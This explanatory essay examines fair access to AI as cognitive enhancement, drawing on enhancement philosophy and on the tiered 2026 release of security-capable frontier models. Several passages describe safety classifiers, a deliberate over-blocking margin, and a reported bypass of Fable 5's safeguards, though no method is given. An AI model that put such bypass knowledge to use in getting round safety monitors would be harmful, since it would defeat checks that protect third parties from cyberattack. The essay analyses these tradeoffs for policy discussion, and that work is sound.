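# Fair access to AI cognitive enhancement and restrictions made for safety

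## In what sense is AI assistance a cognitive enhancement?

Cognitive enhancement is any means of improving a person's ability to think, learn, remember or decide. Philosophers debated it at length in the 2000s, mostly in relation to drugs, genetic changes and brain implants. One of their worries was that only some people would get these enhancements. AI now enhances people in some of the same ways. A person with a strong model can write software or check a long argument at a level they would not reach alone, so who may use which model has become a question of justice. This question is harder than the older one because AI developers (and sometimes governments) withhold the strongest models from most people to prevent serious harm.

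In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave eleven outside partners and more than 40 other organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mythos Preview was a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, and Anthropic judged that AI could now beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners. A security engineer there could use the model, while one at a small hospital could ask for it and be refused, even though both look after software with undiscovered flaws.

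The refused engineer is invented, but the setting is real. Sha Edathumparampil, the chief digital and information officer of Baptist Health South Florida, complained in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos* that healthcare seemed to be absent from the partner list. Anthropic did include healthcare organisations when it added about 150 partners in June. But it estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, far more than an attack on a small hospital would. Since October 6, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, so the same engineer would have a better chance today.

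If the bank's engineer gained a piece of equipment in April, the hospital has the ordinary complaint of a small buyer who cannot get what a large buyer gets. But if the engineer gained something closer to a sharper mind, the arguments about unequal enhancement apply directly.

### What the older debate counted as enhancement

In *Cognitive Enhancement*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2009) define cognitive enhancement as amplifying or extending the mind's core capacities, which are taking in information, attending to it, understanding it, remembering it and using it to guide behaviour. Their survey of the field reported that modafinil, a drug for narcolepsy, had improved working memory in healthy volunteers. Joe Tsien and co-workers had modified mice to produce more of one part of a brain receptor, and the mice learned faster and remembered better, but also became more sensitive to some kinds of pain.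 Magnetic stimulation through the skull had improved people's performance on certain motor and memory tasks, at some risk of seizures. Profoundly paralysed patients had moved a computer cursor using a single electrode implanted in the brain, but Bostrom and Sandberg doubted that healthy people would want such an implant in the foreseeable future.

Enhancement in this sense differs from therapy, which repairs a particular defect, and an enhanced person need not be brilliant. Someone with a poor natural memory could take an effective memory drug and still remember less than a person with early Alzheimer's disease whose memory was very good before the illness.

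Bostrom and Sandberg also counted tools outside the body as cognitive enhancements, from pen and paper to "remembrance agents", programs that follow what a user is doing and bring up relevant files and emails. They thought computing had produced the most dramatic gains. The effect sizes they gave support their view. Most biomedical techniques improved performance on typical test tasks by perhaps 10 to 20 percent, while trained memory techniques could improve performance on a narrow task by 1000 percent or more.

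However, an intervention counts as an enhancement only if it improves core capacities, not just one narrow skill. Most software in 2009 did not clearly meet this condition. A program for symbolic algebra, for example, helps with algebra and little else. Bostrom and Sandberg noted that external tools were usually specific to a task. They added that people could hand storage and retrieval to a machine, but could not yet hand over to the same extent the knowledge and strategies that turn data into skilled thinking.

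The last of those limits, narrowness, has largely gone, so it no longer keeps AI out of the definition. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its skill in security to its strength in coding and reasoning. It is still doubtful whether the user's capacity has improved or only the machine's.

### Extending a mind, or acting as if someone had enhanced it

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. A DeepMind employee placed the stones where the program recommended. The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, asks whether that employee had in effect become able to play Go better than the world champion.

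Nyholm describes two ways AI assistance could count as cognitive enhancement. The AI might become part of the user's mind, giving it new abilities. Or it might leave the mind unchanged but let the person behave as if it had been enhanced. In that case, Nyholm suggests, the person has become artificially intelligent in certain respects. The second description fits a man who barely knows the rules of Go and gets his moves through a hidden earpiece. It also fits the man in John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following an instruction book, and people outside think he speaks the language.

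The thought that a tool can be part of a mind comes from Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, where a player has to work out whether a falling shape will fit a gap. Turning the shape in the imagination takes about 1000 milliseconds. Turning it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to choose the button, and players turn shapes on the screen partly in order to find out whether they fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that if we would call a process thinking when it happened in the head, we should call it thinking when part of it happens on a screen. A person and an external object form what they call a coupled system when three things hold:

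- influence runs both ways, and every component plays an active causal part;
- the components jointly govern behaviour in the way that cognition usually does;
- taking the external component away lowers the person's competence, as removing part of the brain would.

Clark and Chalmers set further conditions for beliefs, which they draw from the example of a man named Otto. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook, including the address of a museum. They say he believes that the museum is on 53rd Street even before he looks it up, just as other people believe what they have stored in memory. The information in the notebook counts as a belief because the notebook is a constant in his life, he can easily get at the information, and he automatically endorses what he reads there. A fourth condition, which Clark and Chalmers regard as open to dispute, is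 that he consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past and that it is in the notebook for that reason.

To apply these conditions to the bank's engineer, suppose she works with the model all day, pointing it at a piece of code, reading what it finds and telling it where to look next. Each affects what the other does, and her results would be worse without it. That looks like a coupled system. The model is also easy to reach and a constant part of her work.

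AI assistance fits the condition of automatic endorsement less well. A competent engineer checks what a model reports before acting on it, and Anthropic describes checking, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck now that models find so many. Taken literally, the condition would make a gullible user's mind more extended than a careful user's, which seems a good reason not to treat it as a measure of enhancement. Clark and Chalmers had stored beliefs in mind, like those in Otto's notebook, which Otto had already vetted when he wrote them down. The flaws that a model reports are new to the engineer, so she can't have vetted them in advance, and the condition of past endorsement fails too.

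Much AI work involves no back-and-forth with a user. Mythos Preview found nearly all the flaws that Anthropic reported in April, and developed many of the attacks that exploit them, without any human steering. Nyholm cites the philosopher Karina Vold, who argues that the more independently an AI system operates, the less sense it makes to see it as an extension of anyone's mind. Chalmers has similarly suggested that ChatGPT might work too independently of its user to count as one. If they are right, the extended-mind reading is least suited to the work AI does best, and it will probably apply to a smaller share of use as models take on longer tasks alone.

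In the 1998 paper, however, Clark and Chalmers allowed that a person's beliefs might be embodied partly in a secretary, an accountant or a collaborator, all of whom act with far more independence than a chatbot. But even if an accountant can hold some of a client's beliefs about her money, it does not follow that the client has worked out a new tax plan when the accountant has. The passage therefore gives much more support for treating AI as part of a person's mind when it remembers for them than when it reasons for them.

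The man at the Go board meets only some of the same conditions. AlphaGo's advice was always available, he followed it without question, and he would have played far worse without it. By those measures he was closer to Otto than the careful engineer is. He fails on two-way influence, because his thinking did not affect the moves, and on constancy, because the arrangement lasted for only one match. He does not have to meet every condition for the as-if reading to apply, since it concerns only what he could do while he was receiving the advice.

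Nyholm worries that this sets too low a bar for enhancement, and considers whether deserving praise would be a better test. People usually earn praise through effort, talent, sacrifice or some other excellence, and following AlphaGo's instructions required none of these. By that test the employee was not truly enhanced, and neither is a student who hands in an essay that a chatbot wrote.

The praise test seems right for exams and contests, whose purpose is to find out something about the person. Bostrom and Sandberg similarly argue that whether students who take stimulants are cheating depends on whether school is a competition for grades or a place to learn. The test seems wrong for the hospital. If attackers get into its systems through a flaw that the bank's engineer found first, the harm is the same whether or not the engineer deserved credit for finding it. Most complaints about unequal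 access concern what people can do and what happens to them as a result, and for those the as-if reading is enough. The extended-mind reading adds something only when somebody takes away a tool that a person already thinks with.

Nyholm also applies both readings to groups. An organised group may have something like a mind of its own, which AI could extend, or AI may let the group behave as if it were cleverer than it is. Nyholm finds enhancement more plausible for groups than for individuals, partly because, as the philosopher Christian List argues, a group's intelligence is never the natural intelligence of any one member. This fits the opening case fairly well, since Anthropic admitted organisations to Project Glasswing. The complaint then belongs to the hospital and, through it, its patients, more than to the engineer who filled in the form.

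It also changes what the complaint is about. The hospital may benefit from Mythos without using it, if the companies that make its software use the model to find flaws and then release patches. Brent Lamm, the chief information officer of UNC Health, told Becker's Hospital Review that he hoped for this. Glynn Stanton of Yale New Haven Health noted that this would leave a gap, because hospitals rely on old systems that nobody will patch.

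### How AI differs from a pill

A student who has taken modafinil keeps the effect until it wears off, but most people reach frontier models through the provider's computers, and the provider can cut off access at once. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US export control directive that barred foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two models. To comply, it had to disable both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bostrom and Sandberg had described a milder version of this problem, noting that some enhancements depend on a supply whose interruption could leave users impaired.

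A developer's control over AI access slightly weakens the complaint of people who lack it, because the developer could close the gap within a day, whereas a gap in genes would last for life and pass to children. But that control also gives people who have access a complaint that hardly arises with drugs. They are open to what political philosophers call domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not the other ever uses it. And if the model has become part of how someone thinks, then by Clark and Chalmers's reasoning, interfering with that person's surroundings may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person.

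A company that hosts a model can also inspect requests and block answers, whereas a drug company can't know what a student thinks about on modafinil. Bostrom and Sandberg listed privacy among the risks of enhancement by software, and this risk applies to every user of a hosted model. But monitoring also strengthens the refused engineer's complaint. If Anthropic can tell a hospital checking its own code from an attacker checking someone else's, it could restrict harmful uses and has less reason to exclude users. How much this helps depends on how well the filters work, and in June 2026 Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to release Mythos-level capabilities to everyone. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes how Anthropic loosens the filters for organisations that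 pass its vetting, so two customers of the same model may get different answers to the same request.

Open-weight models escape both kinds of control because their developers publish the trained parameters, and anyone with enough computing power can run them. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Inequality* that an obstacle remains, because who benefits then depends on computing power and engineering skill, and richer organisations have more of both.

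Bostrom and Sandberg asked whether future enhancements would be expensive, like good schools, or cheap, like caffeine. AI is both, because providers sell it under tiered access, in which different groups get models, or settings of one model, of different strength. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million tokens (fragments of text) that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes, and twice that for a faster mode. Reading ten million tokens of code once and writing one million tokens of findings would cost $120, or $240 in the faster mode. The same job would have cost $375 at April's Mythos Preview prices. A real search would go over the code many times, but the fee for the model still seems smaller than the wages of the people who must check and repair what it finds.

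Where the cheap tier is good enough for the purpose, tiered pricing weakens the complaint that access is unfair, since a poor user then gets most of the benefit. But the complaint is stronger where speed or a small gain in quality decides the outcome, because a richer user can always buy a little more of it, whereas a given dose of a pill works no better for people who pay extra.

The hospital was kept out in April by vetting, not by money. Mythos Preview came under trusted access, a tier open only to people or organisations that a developer or government has vetted. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the result as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders may use the most advanced tools. Prescriptions restrict access to drugs in a roughly similar way. Bostrom and Sandberg observed that people with good connections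 and good information find a doctor willing to prescribe an enhancer, while others go without. A vetting scheme can be fairer than that if its criteria are public and people can meet them. Where the criteria favour large organisations, as they seem to have done in the first months of Project Glasswing, the complaint is stronger than it would be against a high price, because those excluded cannot gain access by saving money.

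The largest difference is that AI can act for its user. A drug makes a person more alert for some hours, but that person still has to do the work. An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, does the work itself. Sharp and colleagues therefore describe agents as delegates, and distinguish whether a person can get an agent, how good it is, and how many the person can run. Someone who runs many agents in parallel has something like a workforce, which more pills could not provide, although the returns can fall sharply when the agents are all alike. Agents may also interact directly, for instance when a shop's agent bargains with a customer's, and the party with the weaker agent may get a worse deal.

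Vold's argument implies that this kind of delegation hardly extends the user's mind, but it may still raise a new issue of fairness. Rich people have always employed better lawyers, and Sharp and colleagues accept that societies tolerate large differences in access to expert help. They leave open whether agents call for a stricter standard. Agents probably widen the gap more than lawyers do, because even a rich client can employ only so many lawyers, while a user can run more agents by paying for more computing power. Delegation therefore strengthens the complaint of people without access to AI, even though it weakens the claim that AI enhances its users.

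People may object to such differences for different reasons, and philosophers have names for the main ones. Egalitarianism is the view that it is in itself bad or unjust if some have less than others through no fault of their own. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Sufficientarianism is the view that justice requires everyone to have enough, and that inequality above that level matters little or not at all. A positional good is one whose value to its holder depends on how much of it others have. Coercion means getting someone to do something by threatening to leave them worse off if they refuse.

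### The conflict with safety

The debate about drugs was mostly about danger to the person who takes them. Bostrom and Sandberg suggested treating that risk as medicine treats the risk of cosmetic surgery, where the patient hears the advice, weighs the risk and decides. That works because the person who takes the risk also bears it. They also knew of no public policy intended to limit or reduce cognitive capacity, and took this as a sign that society is implicitly committed to better thinking. The directive of June 2026, issued for the sake of national security, comes close to such a policy on the as-if reading, because it reduced what people were able to do, even though it lowered nobody's native intelligence.

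The danger from a model like Mythos is to third parties. Finding flaws in software is a dual-use capability, useful for both protection and attack, and a user's consent does not protect the people that user attacks. This is the reason for safety restrictions, which are limits that a developer or government sets on who may use an AI capability, or for what, to prevent serious harm. Anthropic says its first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks, and it expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced tools to defend themselves. But it also said in June that it could not yet release those tools to everyone safely, and that many other companies would probably have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards.

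Wide access spreads both the benefits and the dangers. If Anthropic gives the model to everyone who maintains a hospital's computers, they can look for vulnerabilities in their own systems, but some people who get access under the same policy will look for them in other people's. If it limits the model to a few hundred large organisations, most attackers will have to wait for access, but so will small hospitals that need it to defend themselves.

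## Which AI capabilities are withheld, from whom and why?

Developers withhold particular abilities more often than whole models. These are chiefly the ability to break into computers and some kinds of help with biology. For most kinds of work, a paying customer in December 2026 can use the same underlying model as the version Anthropic reserves for vetted security teams. Developers also keep some models to themselves, and for two weeks in June a government order left every customer without Anthropic's two newest models.

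### The tiers in December 2026

Developers use some frontier models only inside the company. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a November description of one such model by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic had delayed the model's full internal deployment and limited its use while testing continued, so even its own staff could not use it freely. Outsiders can rarely judge how far such models are ahead of those on sale (the internal-external gap), but a few can because Anthropic has given evaluators such as METR and SecureBio much the same access as its employees.

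Claude Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, is available only through trusted access. Organisations that work on security or biomedical research can apply through separate verification programmes for the two fields, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Members of Project Glasswing are moving into the security programme at its Specialized Access level. OpenAI runs a comparable scheme for security called Daybreak. Biology raises the same dual-use problem, and OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind, its life-science research model, to vetted organisations.

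Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, the same model as Mythos 5.2 but with stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models block most cybersecurity work. These safeguards depend heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and intervene when a request or an answer looks dangerous. When a classifier stopped a request to the first version, Fable 5, the user saw a notice and got an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

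Anthropic deliberately sets these classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. Many tricks for getting past a classifier work only slightly, so a user who finds one can usually get help only with a request inside the margin, such as a routine code check, and not with an attack. The margin also means more refusals for honest users. Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and described this as a tradeoff for offering the model's other abilities to everyone.

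Since August, businesses on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have also been able to have Mythos 5 scan code they own, through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they cannot instruct the model themselves, so they cannot ask it for an attack. Anthropic considers direct access the riskiest kind because a malicious user can try to steer the model. It is working with security companies to build Mythos into their products in a way that also avoids giving users direct access.

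Open-weight models, such as the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot, are the least restricted. Before publishing a model, Moonshot can train it to refuse some requests, but the company has no control over the copies afterwards.

### Giving defenders a head start

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, its Mythos Preview model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic could not yet release the model safely, and it expected other developers to catch up soon. It gave the model first to organisations that build or maintain widely used software, hoping they would repair the worst flaws before attackers had tools as good. It offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the work.

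Axios reported that organisations outside the group spent the next two months lobbying to get in. The expansion on June 2 added organisations from 15 countries and brought the total to about 200. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the newcomers. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the Financial Times reported that they included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. A rejected applicant therefore could not compare itself with the full list of those admitted, which matters for whether the selection was fair.

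OpenAI chose a similar approach within weeks. On May 7 it began a limited preview of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a version of its main model with fewer restrictions on security work, as it announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). OpenAI launched Daybreak a few days later. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches Daybreak to take on Anthropic’s Mythos in cyber defence* (2026) described three versions of one model, the ordinary one with standard safeguards and two others that OpenAI kept for users it had checked.

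In August OpenAI divided Daybreak into two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general-purpose model GPT‑5.6 Sol without the filters that screen other people's security requests. Daybreak Red adds GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less often. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the results of an internal test made up of advanced security requests, such as joining several flaws into one working attack:

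| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access makes almost no difference on this test. It removes the outer filters, but Sol's own training still leads it to refuse. Blue should help much more with everyday defence, such as reviewing code or investigating a break-in. OpenAI recommends Blue for this kind of work, which the test does not measure.

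The two models are much closer in skill than these percentages suggest. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber did better than Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks in one set of exercises, but Sol did better in a harder set under the standard limits, and also at finding flaws and writing them up. So OpenAI seems to be withholding mostly compliance with certain requests from people without Red access, and only a little additional skill.

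Individuals, as well as organisations, can apply to Daybreak. OpenAI checks their identity, monitors what they do, and has them attest that their use is legitimate. Since September 1 it has also required individual users to log in with a hardware security key.

### The order of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this kind. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on such safeguards.

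Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received the export control directive that led it to switch off both models. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The order applied to foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States. Americans lost access too, because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide for clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation and advised AI companies to consider whether they need nationality checks.

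The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details. Anthropic understood the concern to be a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, found by researchers at Amazon. Anthropic tested the report and concluded that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. This is the judgement of the company whose product the government had stopped, but others can check it fairly easily because most of the models it named were on sale.

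Anthropic complied but objected to the standard. It argued that any safeguard in use today has some narrow gaps, so if one such gap were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything new. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done under a law, through a transparent process based on technical facts.

On June 26 the government cleared Mythos 5 for about 100 US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming than before. Anthropic promised to give government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and to set aside computing power for their research. On June 30 Anthropic and the government were still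 discussing when the other Glasswing partners, including the international ones, could have Mythos 5.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT‑5.6

The government also influenced OpenAI's next release, without a formal order. Earlier in June, President Trump had told federal agencies to set up a framework for companies to voluntarily show the government new models up to 30 days before release (Fortune, 2026). When OpenAI announced GPT‑5.6 on June 26, it limited access at the government's request to a small group of partners and told the government who they were.

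GPT-5.6 launched with around 20 partners, and the government had to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The limits were more severe than OpenAI had expected. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes a memo in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach.

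OpenAI made the same objection publicly. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) accepts this kind of government process as a short-term step but not as the "long-term default", on the grounds that the process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including defenders against cyberattacks and partners abroad. OpenAI went along with the request because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

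The preview covered all three sizes of GPT‑5.6, not just the strongest. OpenAI described the middle one, Terra, as about as good as GPT‑5.5, which it had released in April, so the public was mainly waiting for a lower price. The case for caution was stronger for Sol, the largest, which OpenAI called its most capable model yet for cybersecurity. Even so, in tests on two web browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself.

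### Anthropic's pause in November

On November 30 Amodei announced several delays, one of which directly limits what the public can use. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse, because it found them "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause applies to future models, since Fable 5.2 had come out three weeks before the announcement.

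Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company wants the time to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. It is moving more than 100 employees from model-building teams to this kind of work. Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the decision and said the delay could grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

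Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he thinks developers need to slow down, and he wants legislation that would require it. Anthropic's pause, unlike the order in June, was voluntary, and the company can end it when it chooses.

### Five reasons why people go without

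Developers most often cite misuse as their reason for restricting access. This explains the limits on security and biology well, but it explains much less about who can use a frontier model for other purposes. In *Cut Off*, the AI policy writer Leicht argued that access to the best models would soon be scarce for several reasons at once. Leicht wrote this in the spring, after Anthropic and OpenAI had restricted their security models but before the order of June 12.

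One of those reasons is fear of copying. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, which is much cheaper than building one from scratch. Leicht puts companies that do this, such as China's DeepSeek, six to nine months behind the leaders. If a rival can catch up in six months, the original developer has only that long to earn back what it spent. Leicht therefore expects developers to demand more proof of identity and set conditions based on a customer's location. Distillation is already among the subjects on which Fable 5 may hand a request to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to legost.in's third-party guide, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Developers also worry that someone will steal a model's weights, so they are reluctant to run their best models in foreign data centres with poor security.

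A shortage of computing power also limits access, even for customers nobody suspects of misuse. Every answer from an AI model uses chips that could be serving someone else, whereas selling another licence for ordinary software costs almost nothing. OpenAI announced a much faster version of Sol for July, but offered it to only some customers at first while it added capacity. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic let most subscribers use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week, and charged separately for use after that. Such limits affect everyone, but they matter most to people who can't pay for more.

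Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 cost the same, so price doesn't determine who gets the less restricted one. OpenAI charges more for its more capable models, so price does affect which one a customer gets. At launch, GPT‑5.6 Sol cost five times as much per token as Luna, the smallest. Leicht expects the best model at any given time to keep getting more expensive, even as older levels of ability become cheap. So far, Anthropic's list prices have fallen by about two-thirds between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.2, but this is only weak evidence against Leicht because a newer model may use more tokens on the same job.

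States also have interests of their own. An intelligence agency that knows of a secret flaw in foreign software may want it left unrepaired, and Leicht suggests that such an agency would want to see what Mythos can find before the defenders do. A government might also offer or refuse access in trade negotiations. It is hard to tell how much these motives mattered in June. The order cited only national security, and a worry about attackers could explain it. But when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the order had been lifted, he said the review had been meant to ensure alignment across the government and "strengthen America's leadership in AI" (post quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The second aim has little to do with whether a safeguard works. Anthropic had used similar language in April, when it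 argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI.

Leicht's main claim is that these causes strengthen one another. Developers first restrict a model because criminals might misuse it. Officials see that this also serves the national interest and turn the developers' choice into a rule. Once officials have a say over who gets access, they can use it for purposes other than preventing misuse. Scarce computing power makes restricting access easier, because a developer that can't serve all its customers loses little by dropping some of them. Scarcity also gives politicians a reason to put their own country's companies first. Leicht cites an earlier US proposal to give Americans first refusal on American-made chips, and thinks the same could happen with access to models.

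Suppose a small software company in Portugal wants to use Mythos to check its product. Nobody there is a criminal, but the company has to prove that to Anthropic without a compliance department. If it uses the model heavily, it may look like it is trying to copy the model. It would bring Anthropic little revenue for the computing power and vetting it needs. In June, its employees' nationality alone would have excluded them. Better classifiers would help with the first problem and perhaps the second, but low revenue or a nationality rule could still shut the company out.

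Leicht predicted that the US government would see a new model first, followed by trusted defenders, most of them American, and then by companies that pass strict identity checks. Everyone else would get the model in a limited form, through products that other companies control. Several later events fit this. The government saw GPT‑5.6 before customers did, US organisations got Mythos 5 back before foreign ones, and Claude Security gives its users the results of Mythos without access to the model. Fable 5 fits less well, because Leicht expected most people to wait some months for a new model. The public got Fable 5 on the same day that the Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, with the security and biology functions restricted and nearly everything else intact.

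## Does access to AI narrow or widen gaps between people?

Access to AI has narrowed some gaps and widened others. Where many people do the same well-defined job, AI assistants have mostly helped weaker workers more than strong ones. Among small business owners in Kenya, an AI adviser seems to have helped those who were doing well and harmed those who were struggling. These results come from models released in 2023 or earlier. The newer evidence, on agents that do whole tasks, is scarcer and less consistent.

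### Experiments with early assistants

The economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang published an early online experiment on this question in 2023. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the experiment found that ChatGPT raised productivity on professional writing tasks and narrowed the gap between workers. Three larger studies looked at people's ordinary work instead.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small US businesses by chat. An assistant that ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, suggested replies. The company gave workers access at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare workers who had the assistant with those who did not yet have it. Managers chose the order, so access was not randomised,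 although a pilot with about 50 workers gave similar results.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomised experiments covering 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer. In 2022 and 2023, the companies gave randomly chosen developers GitHub Copilot earlier than others. At the time, Copilot was an autocomplete tool that suggested lines of code as developers typed.

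*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, many of whom sold food, clothes or farm produce. About half, chosen at random, got a GPT-4 business adviser that answered through WhatsApp. The rest got links to standard training guides, which they seem to have ignored. The entrepreneurs reported their revenue and profit in three surveys before the adviser became available and four afterwards, between May and November 2023.

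| Study | Average effect | Weaker or newer people | Stronger or longer-serving people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 15% more problems solved per hour | 36% more (least skilled fifth) | No significant change (most skilled fifth) |
| Cui and colleagues | 26% more completed tasks | 39% more (newer staff at Microsoft) | 13% more (longer-serving staff at Microsoft) |
| Otis and colleagues | No significant change in revenue and profit | Nearly 10% worse | Perhaps 15% better |

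The developer figures are the least certain. The average gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 46 percent. If newer and longer-serving staff gained equally, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in five. In Kenya, the statistical evidence is fairly clear for the loss among weaker owners but only suggestive for the gain among stronger ones.

The customer support study gives the best evidence that AI can narrow gaps between workers. After two months, new workers who had the assistant from the start solved 2.5 problems an hour, a rate that workers without it took eight to ten months to reach. The most skilled workers solved a slightly smaller share of problems than before, and their customers were a little less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these skilled workers may have accepted adequate answers from the assistant when they would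 otherwise have written better ones.

But the same figures also show a new inequality. The assistant brought new workers closer to their experienced colleagues and put them far ahead of other new workers who lacked it. So a tool that narrows gaps among its users can widen the gap between users and everyone else. In jobs like this one, the least skilled workers lose the most when they don't have access.

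A smaller gap in output may not mean a smaller gap in income. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or on how many people the company later hired. Sharp and colleagues cite studies of industries exposed to AI in which hiring for junior roles has declined, while employment of senior workers has held steady or grown. AI could therefore help new workers who have jobs while leaving fewer such jobs for others.

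### Why a tool can level in one setting and stratify in another

The customer support assistant learned from past chats, and its developers gave extra weight to those of the best workers. By accepting its suggestions, weaker workers could use the methods of better colleagues, while the best workers mostly saw their own. The suggestions were also fairly safe to trust, partly because the system made none when it had too little training data on a topic. The fifth of workers who followed them most closely in the first month gained close to 25 percent, compared with 10 percent for the fifth who followed them least, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

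*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a partly similar pattern from a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba. Chats got shorter and customers gave higher ratings, but the AI disrupted top performers' work. Customers were also no less likely to return with another request within three days, so the service became more pleasant but didn't solve more of their problems.

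Small businesses have no comparable set of known right answers. The Kenyan adviser offered three to five suggestions at a time, and the owner had to choose among them. One milk seller had raised prices after the supplier charged more, and had lost some customers. The adviser suggested five responses, and the seller picked flexible pricing. The adviser's next list included bulk discounts and "buy one get one free" offers. A discount may bring customers back, but it can also wipe out the profit on milk that now costs the seller more.

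Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, so Otis and colleagues attribute the difference in results to which advice the owners chose to follow. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), they say the weaker owners lost out because they followed generic or misleading advice that they lacked the judgement to filter out.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose good advice raises an owner's profit by 15 percent and bad advice lowers it by 10 percent. An owner who picks good advice four times in five gains 10 percent on average, and one who picks it once in five loses 5 percent, even though both read the same lists. An owner has to pick good advice more than 40 percent of the time to gain from using the adviser.

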